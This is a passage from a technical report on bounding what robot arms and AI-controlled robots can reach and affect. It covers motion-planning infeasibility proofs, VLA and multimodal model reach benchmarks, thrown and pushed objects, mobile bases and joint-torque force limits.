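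Most of the speed comes from ruling out many cells with one collision check. If the second link hits an obstacle, moving the joints beyond it doesn't help, so the program marks every cell with the same values for the first two joints as blocked. In the wall-and-post example, a single check of the upper link at angle zero rules out a whole column of the grid. For one four-joint robot, checking every cell of a 10° grid took about 58 minutes, while the sampling method proved infeasibility in 0.6 seconds. Across all scenes, average times on a laptop were 0.6 to 136 seconds for four joints and 6 to 364 seconds for five.

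The result depends on the grid's step size. Thomas and colleagues show this with a two-link robot that has no path to its goal. A 10° grid gives the right answer, but a 20° grid puts the goal inside an obstacle, and a 30° grid merges all the free regions and suggests that a path exists. These errors only prevent a proof that no path exists. A coarse grid can also produce a false proof, which is far more dangerous. Suppose a program tests each cell of a 10° grid at its centre for the wall with the 2 cm gap. With the elbow at +5°, the forearm fits through the gap only when the shoulder is between about 87.4° and 88.8°. The nearest centres are at 85° and 95°, so the program marks the whole row as blocked and wrongly reports that there is no path.

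To prevent this, Thomas and colleagues require steps so small that no part of the robot moves farther in one step than the thickness of the thinnest obstacle or the width of the narrowest gap. For the 2 cm gap, the limit is a little over 1°. Computing the limit exactly is hard, so they estimate it. In one test, their quick estimate was 7.54°, while a slower calculation with 80,000 random configurations gave 6.97°, so the quick estimate allowed steps that were too large. Their experiments used steps well below the estimates, but the rule itself doesn't subtract the robot's thickness from the distance between obstacles. A 40 mm forearm in a 42 mm gap has only 2 mm of clearance, which a grid sized for a 42 mm gap can easily miss.

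The margin $\rho$ from the section on proving a place out of reach gives a stricter test. We shave $\rho$ off the surface of every link and mark a cell as blocked only if the thinned robot still hits something at the cell's centre. Within the cell, no point of the robot moves more than $\rho$ from its position at the centre, so the full-sized robot hits the same obstacle throughout. A barrier made of such cells proves that no path crosses it. If the post is 2 cm across and the upper link 4 cm wide, steps of up to 3.6° are fine enough to prove that the link can't pass.

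### Proofs that use only some of the joints

Thomas and colleagues proved that no path exists for arms with six and seven joints by checking only the first three joints. The six-joint arm has to put an object into a shelf, and the seven-joint arm has to get out from inside a table. In both scenes, the third link gets stuck. If the first three joints can't get from their starting values to their final values without one of the first three links hitting something, moving the other joints can't help. A grid over three joints was therefore enough, and the proofs took 5 to 14 seconds for the six-joint arm and 15 to 46 seconds for the seven-joint arm. This method works only when the early links cause the blockage, and how to choose the right joints remains an open problem.

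Rath and Thomas take this idea too far. For arms that move in a plane, they find the connected part of the free space that contains the starting configuration of the first two links, then compute every point that the end of the second link can reach within it. This step is correct up to the grid's resolution. But they then claim that if the target isn't among those points, adding more links can't help, which is wrong because extra links make the arm longer. For example, the end of the two-link arm's forearm gets no farther than 0.9 m from the shoulder, but with a 0.1 m hand the arm can touch a point 0.95 m away. A safety check based on their test would wrongly classify that point as out of reach.

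### Finding the obstacles responsible

*Towards Kinematic Actionable Infeasibility Detection in Motion Planning* (Rath, Jindal and Thomas, 2026), which a robotics journal accepted in September 2026, describes a method for detecting infeasibility that also identifies the obstacles in the way. The method uses a signed distance, which is positive when the robot is clear of all obstacles, negative when it overlaps one, and zero when it just touches one. Configurations where the distance is zero form the boundaries of the obstacle region.

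If there is no path from start to goal, the straight line between them must cross the barrier. The program therefore looks for boundary points along this line and follows the boundaries from there, one small simplex at a time. To check whether a boundary encloses a configuration, it draws a ray from the configuration and counts how many times the ray crosses the boundary. An odd number means the configuration is enclosed. The program also records the nearest obstacle at every boundary point, and these records give the list of obstacles that separate start and goal.

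The method took 3 to 7 seconds for arms with four joints and 82 to 261 seconds for arms with five, and the program ran out of memory at six. Rath and colleagues report that it was about ten times as fast as the learned surfaces for four joints and about twice as fast for five. But they compared it with their own implementation of Li and Dantam's 2023 method, not with the 2024 version for graphics cards. That version took 8 and 22 seconds on similar five-joint scenes, though with a more powerful card.

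This guarantee also depends on the mesh's resolution. In a two-dimensional test, a mesh three times as coarse as the one in the main experiments produced a false report of infeasibility. Rath and colleagues suggest a maximum mesh size for each scene but do not prove that it is small enough, leaving that to future work. For one five-joint arm, the suggested maximum was 0.101, and they used 0.1.

Rath and colleagues and Thomas and colleagues both tested their programs on scenes where an ordinary planner had run for 30 minutes or more without finding a path, and they took that failure to mean that no path existed. This is reasonable evidence for comparing running times, but it is the same kind of evidence that the proofs are supposed to replace. Neither paper measures how often its program reports that no path exists when one does, which is the error rate that matters most for a safety limit.

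### Proofs about a roadmap

Planners can also prove a weaker result for arms with more joints. Sung and Stone (2023), in *Motion Planning (In)feasibility Detection using a Prior Roadmap*, start with a roadmap from earlier problems, in which each connection has a probability of being free of collisions. They search in turn for a path from start to goal and for a cut, which is a set of connections whose removal would separate start from goal. The problem is solved if every connection on the path is free, and the roadmap contains no collision-free path if every connection in the cut is blocked.

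The program looks for the most likely path and the most likely cut. The likelihood of a path is the product of its connections' probabilities $p$. Standard search algorithms work with sums, so the program gives each connection a weight of $\log(1/p)$ when it looks for a path and $\log(1/(1-p))$ when it looks for a cut. Each check also guides the next search. For example, if a path turns out to be blocked, any valid cut must include one of its blocked connections.

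Sung and Stone tested this on a seven-joint arm with a roadmap of 10,000 configurations and 60,000 connections, using ten problems with a path and ten without. The search always ends with the right answer for the roadmap, but they note that when the roadmap has a finite number of configurations, a proof of infeasibility is valid only for that roadmap. With 1,000 random samples and a 2 cm gap in the wall, about one roadmap in five has no configuration inside the passage. The program would correctly find that such a roadmap has no path to the target at 20°, even though the arm could reach it.

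The table compares the methods whose claims are about the robot itself. They ran on different hardware and mostly on different scenes, so small differences in time mean little.

| Method | Joints | Average time | What could make the proof false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned surface (Li and Dantam, 2024) | 5 | 8–22 s | A hole between the points checked |
| Learned surface (Li and Dantam, 2024) | 6 | 58–59 s | A hole between the points checked |
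| Grid (Thomas and colleagues) | 4 | 0.6–136 s | A passage narrower than a cell |
| Grid (Thomas and colleagues) | 5 | 6–364 s | A passage narrower than a cell |
| Grid over three joints (Thomas and colleagues) | 6 or 7 | 5–46 s | A passage narrower than a cell |
| Traced boundaries (Rath and colleagues) | 4 | 3–7 s | A passage too narrow for the mesh |
| Traced boundaries (Rath and colleagues) | 5 | 82–261 s | A passage too narrow for the mesh |

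Researchers developed these methods mainly for task planning, in which a robot that can't reach a cup may decide to first move the box blocking it. In that setting, a false proof that no path exists only leads the robot to take an unnecessary step, such as moving the box.

### What the proofs take for granted

Each of these proofs, like a certificate for one pose, covers only a single goal configuration, but a safety limit has to cover everywhere the tip can get from the start. A grid can provide that limit. For every cell in the region that contains the start, the program computes where the tip would be and adds the margin $\rho$ around that position. If the program also used the stricter test for blocked cells, these areas together form an outer bound on where the tip can get from that start. With seven joints, though, the grid is usually too large.

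The proofs also assume that the program knows the exact shape and position of every obstacle. If a camera's estimate makes the post 1 cm too wide, the program may treat an open gap as closed. When proving that no path exists, it is safer to model the obstacles as slightly smaller than they are.

The proofs also hold only if nothing in the scene moves. If somebody opens a gate in the wall, the proof for the target at 20° no longer holds. Both proofs for the two-link arm rely on the shoulder's stops too, because without them the shoulder could turn all the way round and the arm could get past the post from behind.

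The assumption most likely to fail is that the robot never touches anything. Planners rule out paths that involve a collision, but a real arm can still take them. A learned policy may push against the post by mistake, or because pushing has worked before. The list of obstacles from Rath and colleagues' method shows which objects somebody would have to bolt down. For the target at 260°, the only such object is the post. If the arm can push it aside, the proof no longer holds, because the arm can then go round the front.

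## How much of the workspace can AI models judge and use?

A planner searches for a path to a given goal. On a growing number of robots, an AI model chooses the goal, and on some it also moves the arm. To do both, the model must judge whether an object is within reach and get the gripper to it. A model can do one without the other. It may correctly describe a cup as reachable and then miss it with the gripper, or pick up a cup that it would have described as too far away.

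### Judging reach

SayCan, a system that Google researchers published in 2022, handled reach only indirectly. It had a fixed list of skills, such as picking up a sponge. A language model scored how useful each skill would be as the next step, and a second learned model estimated how likely the skill was to succeed in the current scene. The robot carried out the skill with the highest product of the two scores. A low success estimate could mean the sponge was too far away, but it could also mean the robot was bad at picking up sponges, which more training might fix.

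Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *PhysVLM*, point out that planners like SayCan often assume that every object is already within the robot's working area. They built a vision-language model, which answers questions about images in words, and gave it a picture of what the robot can reach. A program makes this picture, the Space-Physical Reachability Map, in four steps:

1. Before the robot starts work, sample joint values within their limits and mark the grid cells that the end-effector reaches, as for any sampled reachability map.
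2. Take a depth image, which records the distance to the surface at each pixel, and convert every pixel into a point in space measured from the robot's base.
3. Look up each point in the grid.
4. Go back to the depth image, cover the parts that are out of reach in grey and outline them.

PhysVLM processes the ordinary photo and the map separately, combines the results, and passes them with the question to a language model with 3 billion parameters. PhysVLM doesn't need the arm's dimensions, so it can work with an arm it was never trained on.

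Like other sampled maps, this one can mark reachable places as unreachable. It also covers only the surfaces the camera can see and does not account for obstacles in the arm's way.

To test the model, Zhou, Tao and colleagues wrote EQA-phys, a set of 1,300 questions about six robot arms. Of these, 1,000 are about four simulated arms of the same types used in the training examples, and 300 are about two real arms that were new to the model. The table shows average scores.

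| Model | Two real arms | Four simulated arms | All six |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysVLM | 63.5 | 74.8 | 71.0 |
| GPT-4o | 59.1 | 56.0 | 57.0 |
| GPT-4o with the map | 67.4 | 58.4 | 61.3 |
| Claude 3.5 | 58.4 | 55.5 | 56.4 |
| Claude 3.5 with the map | 66.3 | 57.4 | 60.3 |

An AI grader produced these scores by giving five points for a completely correct answer and one for a wrong answer, so a model that gets everything wrong still scores 20 out of 100. A model that guessed at random on yes-or-no questions would average 60. If the grader gave only fives and ones, PhysVLM answered about 64% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o about 46%.

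On the real arms, both general models did better than PhysVLM once they had the map, so the special training helped mostly with familiar arms, and much of the benefit that carried over to new arms came from the map. The map already contains the answer, and the model only has to find the object and check whether it is grey. A safety check can do this step without the model by comparing the object's coordinates directly with an outer bound.

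Poor judgement of reach also affects planning. When every object was in range, GPT-4o's plans succeeded 75.9% of the time and PhysVLM's 69.2%. When some objects were out of range and the robot had to move closer first, the success rates fell to 35.8% for GPT-4o and 48.4% for PhysVLM.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 date from 2024. The closest tests of newer models measure how well they estimate depth, which they need to judge reach from a photo. In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model, ordinary camera images and the camera's position and lens data. In three example tasks, its depth estimates were off by an average of 1.9, 3.8 and 3.4 cm. Errors of this size matter mainly near the edge of the workspace. About 9% of the area that the two-link arm's tip can reach lies within 4 cm of the outer circle, where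 a 4 cm error could make a reachable object seem out of reach. Just outside the circle, the same error could make an unreachable object seem reachable.

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes a simulated assembly task in which a peg slipped out of the gripper and fell to the floor. GPT-6 Astra judged the peg out of reach and parked the arms with most of its allotted steps unused. It may well have been right, but nothing physical would have stopped it from moving the arms toward the peg, and it might have judged differently on another run.

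### Reaching for objects that have moved

Most tests of the second ability use vision-language-action (VLA) models, learned policies that take camera images and a verbal instruction and output robot motion. The best-known test is LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks on which many VLA models succeed more than 90% of the time. However, LIBERO places objects almost exactly where they were during training.

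When Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, moved the objects to other sensible positions, the models' scores fell sharply. On one set of tasks, OpenVLA and π0 dropped to zero and the newer π0.5 to 38%. When the target was missing, the arm still went to the target's usual position and grasped the air. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reports drops from 95% to below 30% after modest changes, including changes to the camera's viewpoint and the robot's starting posture, neither of which alters the arm's workspace.

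Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, measured the effect of distance. They moved a bowl, a packet of cream cheese and a wine bottle to six new positions each and ran every model ten times per position. They counted an episode as a reach if the gripper first closed on the requested object, even if the robot did not finish the task.

| Model | Moved less than 20 cm | 20–30 cm | More than 30 cm |
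|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 5% | 2.5% | 0% |
| π0 | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| π0-FAST | 80% | 50% | 3% |
| π0.5 | 100% | 55% | 24% |

The arm can reach much farther than 30 cm, and the failures were not caused by its reach. This table alone therefore does not establish 30 cm as a limit on what π0 can do with this arm.

### Perception, policy or geometry?

A robot may miss a moved object because the model doesn't locate it, because the model locates it but sends the arm elsewhere, or because the arm can't reach it. Zhang and colleagues separated the first two causes by examining VLA models' attention weights, which show how strongly each word of the instruction draws on each small patch of the image. In π0.5, attention from a moved object's name to the object's new position was 6.4 times the average across patches. In π0 and π0-FAST, it was about average. So π0 seems to fail to locate a moved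 object, while π0.5 usually locates it but still reaches for the old position.

Attention weights alone don't prove what drives the arm, so Zhang and colleagues also blocked connections inside π0.5. The instruction can influence the motion directly from the words or through the image, where the object's name picks out the object. In 200 episodes with moved objects, the unaltered model reached the object 29 times under a strict counting rule. That number fell to zero when they blocked the route through the image and rose to 64 when they blocked the direct route. When the objects stood in their usual places, blocking the direct route made almost no difference, and the arm still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes. In training, remembering an object's usual place had worked just as well as looking for the object.

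They then used this result to correct the motion without retraining the model. π0.5 starts from random noise and turns it into a movement in small steps, and at each step the network outputs a velocity $v$ that says how to change the movement. The correction computes this velocity three times, once normally, once with the route through the image blocked ($v_{\text{no image}}$) and once with the direct route blocked ($v_{\text{no direct}}$), and replaces $v$ with

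$$\tilde v = v + 5\,(v - v_{\text{no image}}) - (v - v_{\text{no direct}}).$$

The formula strengthens the first bracket, which is the effect of locating the object in the image, and removes the second, which is the effect of the direct route. On one set of tasks with moved objects, the arm reached the target in 52.6% of episodes, up from 22.0%, and completed the task in 40.8%, up from 16.6%. These gains may be slightly overstated, because Zhang and colleagues chose the factor of 5 using some of the same starting states as in the evaluation.

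The correction made a large difference for some objects. The released version of π0.5 never reached the moved carton of milk in 50 episodes, and the corrected version reached it in 46. The milk was therefore within the arm's reach, and the failure came from the policy. The correction didn't help with a bottle of barbecue sauce, and the model showed little sign of connecting the name with the bottle, which suggests a perception problem.

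The corrected model reached half of the objects that had moved more than 30 cm. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the first bracket with a push in the true direction of the object, it reached 81%. Geometry can therefore explain failure in at most 19% of those episodes, and quite possibly in none.

Another way to rule out geometry as the cause of a model's failures is to give the same tasks to a classical planner. *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this for simulated tasks in which the arm has to avoid a human hand holding an object. The planner CuRobo, given the exact position of everything in the scene, succeeded in 87.0% of attempts, while π0.5 succeeded in 51.3%. In at least 35.7% of attempts, a solution existed and π0.5 didn't carry it out. The planner's failures don't show that the remaining tasks were impossible, for the reasons given in the previous section.

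Some failures have more than one cause. Cui and colleagues describe runs in which π0.5 and other models avoided every obstacle but steered the arm into a posture from which it could hardly move. The arm's geometry restricted its movement in that posture, but the policy had put it there. Other runs ended because time ran out or the gripper grasped a similar-looking object.

Better sensing helps but does not prevent all failures. Zhou, Hou and colleagues tried GPT-6 Astra on four difficult tasks, ten times each. It succeeded in 19 of 40 attempts with camera images alone, 24 with the camera's position and lens data, and 27 with an exact depth map. Even with the exact depth map, about a third of the attempts failed for reasons other than poor depth information.

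On real robots, success can depend on what the camera sees. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* compares how the same model put a flower in a vase using two different robots. On a single-armed robot, the wrist camera couldn't see the vase's mouth, and the model dropped the flower beside the vase. On a two-armed robot, the model moved the free arm until its camera could see the opening and then inserted the flower.

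### Why a low score is not a limit

The places that a policy has reached are only an inner bound on the arm's reach, however often the policy fails elsewhere. Fifty failures in a row would normally justify 95% confidence that the true success rate is below 6%. That conclusion may have been correct for the released π0.5 and the milk, but it applied only to that version of the software. A change to how the software computes its movements raised the success rate to 92%.

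Scores vary even more on RoboDojo, a set of simulated tasks that require precision, memory and long sequences of actions. The table gives results from *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* for different software on the same robots.

| Software controlling the robot | Success rate |
|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 6.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 15.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra reviewing π0.5's proposed movements, four at a time | 25.8% |
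| GPT-6 Astra with notes it made from demonstrations | 29.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra with such notes, reviewing π0.5's proposals | 54.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra with such notes and up to ten times as many steps | 81.9% |

Nobody retrained GPT-6 Astra between these rows. A safety case based on the 6.9% figure would have underestimated what these robots can do by a factor of twelve.

Retraining can further enlarge the set of places a model can use. Cui and colleagues trained π0.5 on demonstrations with varied layouts, camera positions and starting postures. On one group of tasks, the retrained model succeeded 58% of the time without changes to those conditions and 56% to 61% of the time with them. The sensitivity that *LIBERO-Plus* reports is therefore not a fixed property of VLA models.

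A different prompt may be enough to let a model use more of the workspace. On five difficult tasks, Zhou, Hou and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 32 of 50 attempts without help. Written instructions for each step raised this to 39, and adding video frames and a recording of the arm's movements from a successful run raised it to 43. In one task, the model kept trying to grasp a mug from above, where the microwave door blocked the arm. With the recording as a guide, it turned the gripper and got the mug into the microwave. Showing the model only the first and last frames of a successful run made it do worse than with no help, with 23 successes.

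A model can also call a program that solves the geometry. GPT-6 Astra wrote Python programs for inverse kinematics and included them in the notes it prepared from demonstrations. A model that is bad at estimating joint angles can therefore still use almost any pose that such a program can solve.

More attempts also raise the chance of at least one success, and one is enough to create a hazard such as an open gas valve. For objects that had moved more than 30 cm, π0.5 completed 6% of its tasks. At that rate, ten independent attempts would give a 46% chance of at least one success, and fifty would give 95%. Real attempts are not fully independent, because a policy with the wrong location in memory tends to go back to it. Attempts are also harder to repeat on hardware than in simulation. Hard contacts can trigger a protective stop, dropped objects may be gone for good, and one robot hand heated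 up to 62 °C after repeated grasps.

Success rates also don't count much of the contact a robot makes. On one set of LIBERO-PRO tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that SmolVLA, a small VLA model, first closed its gripper on the right object in 88.8% of episodes but completed none of the tasks. If that object had been a fragile vase or a hot pan, the robot would still have touched it in most episodes. When the arm goes to the wrong place, it often goes to whatever now stands where the target used to be.

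### Estimating likely harm

An outer bound treats a shelf that the robot passes every minute the same as a corner that it will probably never visit. To decide which of two hazards within reach to deal with first, someone needs to know how often the robot reaches each, and only measurements can show that. A bound of 0.9 m around the shoulder also doesn't help someone choose between two policies for the same arm, because it applies equally to both.

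Collision rates are more useful for this purpose than success rates. In simulated tests by Cui and colleagues, π0.5 collided with something in 2.7% of episodes on a cluttered table and in 6.3% when the objects were in new places, although its success rate hardly changed. In tasks with a human hand, the collision rate was 10.0%. They caution that a simulation can't fully reproduce real contact, hardware delays or unpredictable people, so the comparison between conditions is more trustworthy than the absolute numbers.

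A low accident rate can be misleading when the robot isn't very capable. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFESTAGE*, warn that a policy may break few safety rules because it rarely acts or fails before it reaches the dangerous part of the task. They therefore report how often a policy completes a task safely and how often it does so unsafely, for example by moving a can that a bottle is resting on.

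Suppose a policy gets to a hot stove in 10% of its runs and has an accident in half of those, causing 5 accidents per 100 runs. After an update, it gets to the stove in 90% of runs. Although it now has an accident in only 20% of those, it causes 18 accidents per 100 runs. An estimate of harm based on the old version would be too low by more than a factor of three, even though the arm and the stove's position are unchanged.

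## What can a robot affect beyond its arm's reach, and with what force?

The 0.9 m limit on the two-link arm assumes an empty gripper and a fixed base. A working robot picks things up, and many robots drive or walk. Some of the reach this adds is easy to calculate, but some has no geometric limit.

### Held objects and the arm's own links

If the arm holds a stick by one end, the other end can reach as far from the shoulder as the combined length of the arm and the stick. A 0.5 m stick increases the radius from 0.9 to 1.4 m and more than doubles the area of the disc. For any object, the length to add is the distance from the gripper to the object's farthest point. Nobody knows in advance where a policy will grip something, so a safe calculation uses the object's longest dimension. For a rope or hose, this is its full length when stretched out.

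The gas valve on the far wall, 2 m from the shoulder, was out of reach of the empty-handed arm, but a 1.2 m broom can reach it. The broom doesn't have to be within 0.9 m either. Suppose a 0.4 m ladle lies 0.8 m from the shoulder and the broom lies 1.2 m away. The arm picks up the ladle, which gives it a reach of 1.3 m, and drags the broom closer. With the broom in its gripper, it can reach 2.1 m. A short procedure accounts for such chains:

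1. List the loose objects within the current radius.
2. Add the longest dimension of any of them to the arm's own 0.9 m.
3. If the new radius takes in more loose objects, go back to step 1.

If the robot could fasten two objects together, their lengths would have to be added.

A map that follows only the tip also omits the space that the links sweep. The two-link arm's links never leave the 0.9 m circle, but on other arms a counterweight or camera bracket may stick out farther than the tip. To bound the whole robot, for each rigid part we add the length of the chain from the shoulder to that part's joint and the distance from the joint to the part's farthest point. The largest total is the bounding radius. The industrial definition of maximum space includes the workpiece for the same reason, and a safety filter has to account for the shape of whatever the gripper holds.

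### A base that moves

A robot on wheels or legs can touch everything within arm's length of any place its base can enter. If $B$ is the set of positions the shoulder can take and $r$ is the arm's radius, the bound is

$$W = \bigcup_{b \in B} \{\, p : \lVert p - b \rVert \le r \,\}.$$

If the two-link arm's shoulder can be anywhere in a 3 m by 2 m rectangle, the bound covers 17.5 m², about seven times the area of the disc around a bolted arm.

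The size of $B$ now matters more than the length of the arm. Without a fence, $B$ extends as far as the floor does, including rooms whose doors the robot can open, and the only limit is time. The wheeled, four-legged robot in Wu, Hu and colleagues (2026), *Learning Whole-Body Kinetic Coordination for Wheeled-Quadruped Long-Range Throwing*, reached about 3 m/s on flat ground, so it could be 30 m away after ten seconds at that speed.

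The base of an arm on a heavy table may move too. Wu and colleagues found that their robot's arm pushed on its body with a peak force of about 406 N during a throw. A table and arm that together weigh 60 kg, on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.4, start to slide at about 235 N.

A humanoid's shoulders can move even when its feet don't, so the bound on its reach has to be measured from its feet. If it can reach 2 m above the floor, its hands can land anywhere within about 2 m of where it stood when it falls, and farther if its feet slip.

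### Dropped and thrown objects

An object that leaves a moving gripper keeps moving. Suppose it leaves at speed $v$ from height $h$ above the floor, and ignore the air. Out of all possible launch angles, the greatest height it can have at a horizontal distance $x$ is

$$z_{\max}(x) = h + \frac{v^2}{2g} - \frac{g x^2}{2v^2},$$

where $g$ is 9.81 m/s². The object can't land beyond the distance at which this height falls to zero, which is

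$$R = \frac{v}{g}\sqrt{v^2 + 2gh}.$$

An object released from a height of 1 m lands at most about 1 m away if released at 2 m/s, and at most about 3.4 m away at 5 m/s. These distances start at the release point, so a bound measured from the shoulder must also include the arm's reach.

If each joint turns at no more than one radian per second, the two-link arm's tip moves at up to 1.3 m/s. If the arm is 1 m above the floor, $R$ is 0.61 m and the bound is 1.51 m from the shoulder. The true limit is about 1.1 m, because this arm can only release things horizontally, and at full stretch it moves them sideways. If the joints can turn at five radians per second, $R$ grows to 5.2 m.

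The first formula also gives the required height of a screen. For objects released at 5 m/s from a height of 1 m, a screen 2 m from the nearest release point must be about 1.5 m high. Smaller obstacles offer little protection. Kasaei and Kasaei (2022), in *Throwing Objects into A Moving Basket While Avoiding Obstacles*, trained an arm to throw objects past obstacles into a basket outside its reach.

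A robot can also throw an object by accident. *AthenaZero* (Morgan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed robot built for fast movements such as throwing and catching. At its highest throwing speeds, the ball tended to slip out of its hand too early. The formula therefore applies to any arm that moves quickly while holding something. Even an emergency stop can throw an object if the gripper loses its hold as the arm brakes.

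A thrown object can leave a robot's gripper faster than the joint speeds suggest. In *TossingBot*, Zeng, Song and colleagues (2019) found that a screwdriver held by its shaft swings forward during a throw and leaves much faster than the gripper moves. Joints without motors can have a similar effect. In *Dynamic Throwing with Robotic Material Handling Machines*, Werner, Nan and colleagues (2024) trained a policy for a 12-ton excavator whose gripper hangs from two free joints. The policy swings the gripper and times the release so that objects land outside the area the machine can reach when it moves slowly. Its training targets were up to 45% beyond the arm's maximum reach.

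A robot can also launch an object without gripping it. AthenaZero hit 27 of 33 balls with a bat. A heavy bat that squarely strikes a resting ball can launch it at up to twice the bat's speed. For a fast shot, doubling the speed roughly quadruples the range.

The formula also fails for objects that glide, such as a plastic plate, and for tools with their own energy source, such as a nail gun. It doesn't account for bouncing or rolling, so the bound for a ball on a level floor should be the whole room.

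Some robots throw part of themselves. *Design and Control of a Novel 3D Casting Manipulator* (Fagiolini, Belo and colleagues) describes a small robot that throws its end-effector on a cable and steers it in flight with the cable. A bound on this robot's reach has to include the full length of the cable.

### How far robots have thrown

Zeng and colleagues used an ordinary industrial arm, the UR5, to throw toy blocks, plastic fruit and office supplies into boxes just outside its reach. The arm hit the right box in 84.7% of throws with objects it had trained on and 82.3% with new ones. Fifteen people who tried the same task with the new objects averaged 80.1%.

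*A Solution to Adaptive Mobile Manipulator Throwing* (2022) computes all the combinations of gripper position and velocity from which a released object would land on a given target. The robot lets go once its gripper enters this set. The method finds a suitable throw within a millisecond. Someone who wants to protect a valve could compute the set for that valve and check whether the gripper can ever enter it.

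Later robots have thrown with their whole bodies. In *Whole-Body Dynamic Throwing with Legged Manipulators* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2024), a humanoid threw a ball 13.8 m, 4.95 m farther than its best arm-only throw that kept the robot stable. For this throw, the robot replayed a movement from simulation. In five attempts at a target 4 m away, it missed by an average of 80 cm.

Wu and colleagues compared the same two approaches in simulation. Their robot's best throw was 16.7 m with an optimised arm movement and 28.25 m when it coordinated its body with its arm. They calculated these distances from the speed, angle and height of release, ignoring air resistance. The real robot averaged 18.7 m on flat ground, but this includes the run-up, so the ball flew less far.

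The table shows the ranges calculated with the formula for the fastest releases in three papers from 2026, all from a height of 1 m. One of the papers, Mahboob and Weng (2026), *Throwing a Tight Spiral American Football by a Humanoid Robot*, used a commercial humanoid, the Unitree G1.

| Robot and object | Source | Release speed | Range by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree G1, American football | Mahboob and Weng | 5.35 m/s | 3.8 m |
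| Wheeled quadruped, tennis ball (simulated) | Wu and colleagues | 16.65 m/s | 29 m |
| AthenaZero, baseball | Morgan and colleagues | 21.4 m/s | 48 m |
| AthenaZero, tennis ball | Morgan and colleagues | 30.8 m/s | 98 m |

For AthenaZero, 98 m is a safe outer bound on a throw at 30.8 m/s, not a prediction. At that speed, the air drag on a tennis ball is roughly twice its weight, so the ball would fall far short of 98 m. Morgan and colleagues tested the robot in a laboratory over 7.3 m.

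The robot's fastest throw so far was 30.8 m/s, but that isn't a reliable upper limit. Morgan and colleagues list a peak speed of 66 radians per second for the shoulder joints. The arm is about 0.68 m long, so one shoulder joint at that speed would move the hand at about 45 m/s, though the arm may never have enough room to accelerate to that speed.

Range is also a poor guide to harm. The Engineer's *Take cover, BigDog can throw bricks* reports that BigDog, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, threw a 35 lb (16 kg) cinder block just over 17 ft (5.2 m). That takes roughly 300 J if the block is released from a height of 1 or 2 m, compared with about 27 J for AthenaZero's fastest tennis ball.

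According to *Catch, Throw, Repeat* (2026), most earlier throwing robots don't use vision to correct the movement once the release has begun. Such a robot would not react to a person who stepped in the way then. After the release, a stop button can't stop the thrown object, and AthenaZero's fastest ball would cover 7.3 m in about a quarter of a second.

### Pushed objects, spills and switches

A robot can affect things beyond its arm's reach by tipping over a tall object. Suppose a bookcase 2 m high and 0.3 m deep stands with its front 0.85 m from the shoulder. If the arm pushes it over backwards, it pivots on its rear edge and its top lands about 3.15 m from the shoulder. If the bookcase is evenly loaded and has a total mass of 40 kg, it starts to tip when the arm pushes at a height of 1 m with about 59 N, roughly the weight of 6 kg. Its contents may slide farther, and it may knock over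 something else.

How far a pushed object slides depends on the floor. A box that leaves the gripper at 1.3 m/s stops after about 29 cm if the friction coefficient is 0.3. A trolley at the same speed may roll until it hits a wall.

Liquids spread until something contains them. If a spill settles at a depth of 2 mm, a ten-litre bucket covers 5 m² of floor. A tap has no such limit, because the water keeps running after the arm turns it on once. The water may reach a socket or the floor below.

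A robot's geometry limits which controls it can press, but not what those controls do. The same light push can switch on a lamp, start a conveyor belt in another building or delete a file. The effect depends on what the switch is connected to, which can't be calculated from the robot's link lengths. A door handle is also a control, because a mobile robot that opens the door enlarges the area its base can enter.

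The remedy is to control what people place within reach. For every object inside the bound, someone has to list how long it is, whether it could fall over or roll away, what it contains and what it is connected to. They can then move it, fasten it down, cover it or disconnect it. The gas valve at 2 m can stay where it is if nobody keeps a broom in the kitchen, or if the valve has a locked cover. The people who use the room have to update the list whenever somebody puts something new on the counter.

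### Pushing with a nearly straight arm

Reach doesn't determine how hard the arm can press. If the joints turn slightly while the tip presses on something, the work the joint torques do must equal the work done at the tip, ignoring friction and the arm's weight. The Jacobian $J$ converts joint speeds into tip velocity, so this balance gives the joint torques $\tau$ needed for a tip force $F$:

$$\tau = J^{\mathsf T} F.$$

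Mahboob and Weng use the same relation for their humanoid to convert forces on its fingertips and feet into forces on its joints.

When the two-link arm points straight ahead along the $x$-axis, the relation becomes

$$\tau_1 = 0.9\,F_y, \qquad \tau_2 = 0.4\,F_y.$$

If the shoulder motor can produce 30 N·m and the elbow motor 12 N·m, the arm can push sideways with at most 30 N, because the elbow reaches its limit first. The force along the arm, $F_x$, doesn't appear in either equation because the links and bearings carry it without any motor torque. Torque limits therefore don't limit the force along the arm if a moving base drives the straight arm into somebody.

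With the arm exactly straight, the motors can't create such a force themselves, but with the elbow slightly bent they can. For a push directly away from the shoulder, the elbow's 12 N·m allows a force of

$$F = \frac{12\,r}{0.2\,|\sin q_2|},$$

where $r$ is the distance from shoulder to tip.

| Elbow angle | Greatest outward push | Distance left until the arm is straight |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 38 N | 26 cm |
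| 20° | 156 N | 13.5 mm |
| 10° | 310 N | 3.4 mm |
| 2° | about 1,550 N | 0.14 mm |

A torque limit that looks safe with the elbow at 90° can allow forty times the force when the arm is almost straight. Toggle clamps work on the same principle. The arm's largest forces act over less than a millimetre, so they hardly matter against a cushion but could crack something rigid between the tip and a wall.

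A free-standing robot has a different limit, set by floor friction, because it slips if it pushes too hard. Wu and colleagues' robot weighs about 41 kg, so on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.6 it could push steadily with up to about 240 N. This limit does not apply if the robot braces itself against a wall or hits something while moving.

### The force of a blow

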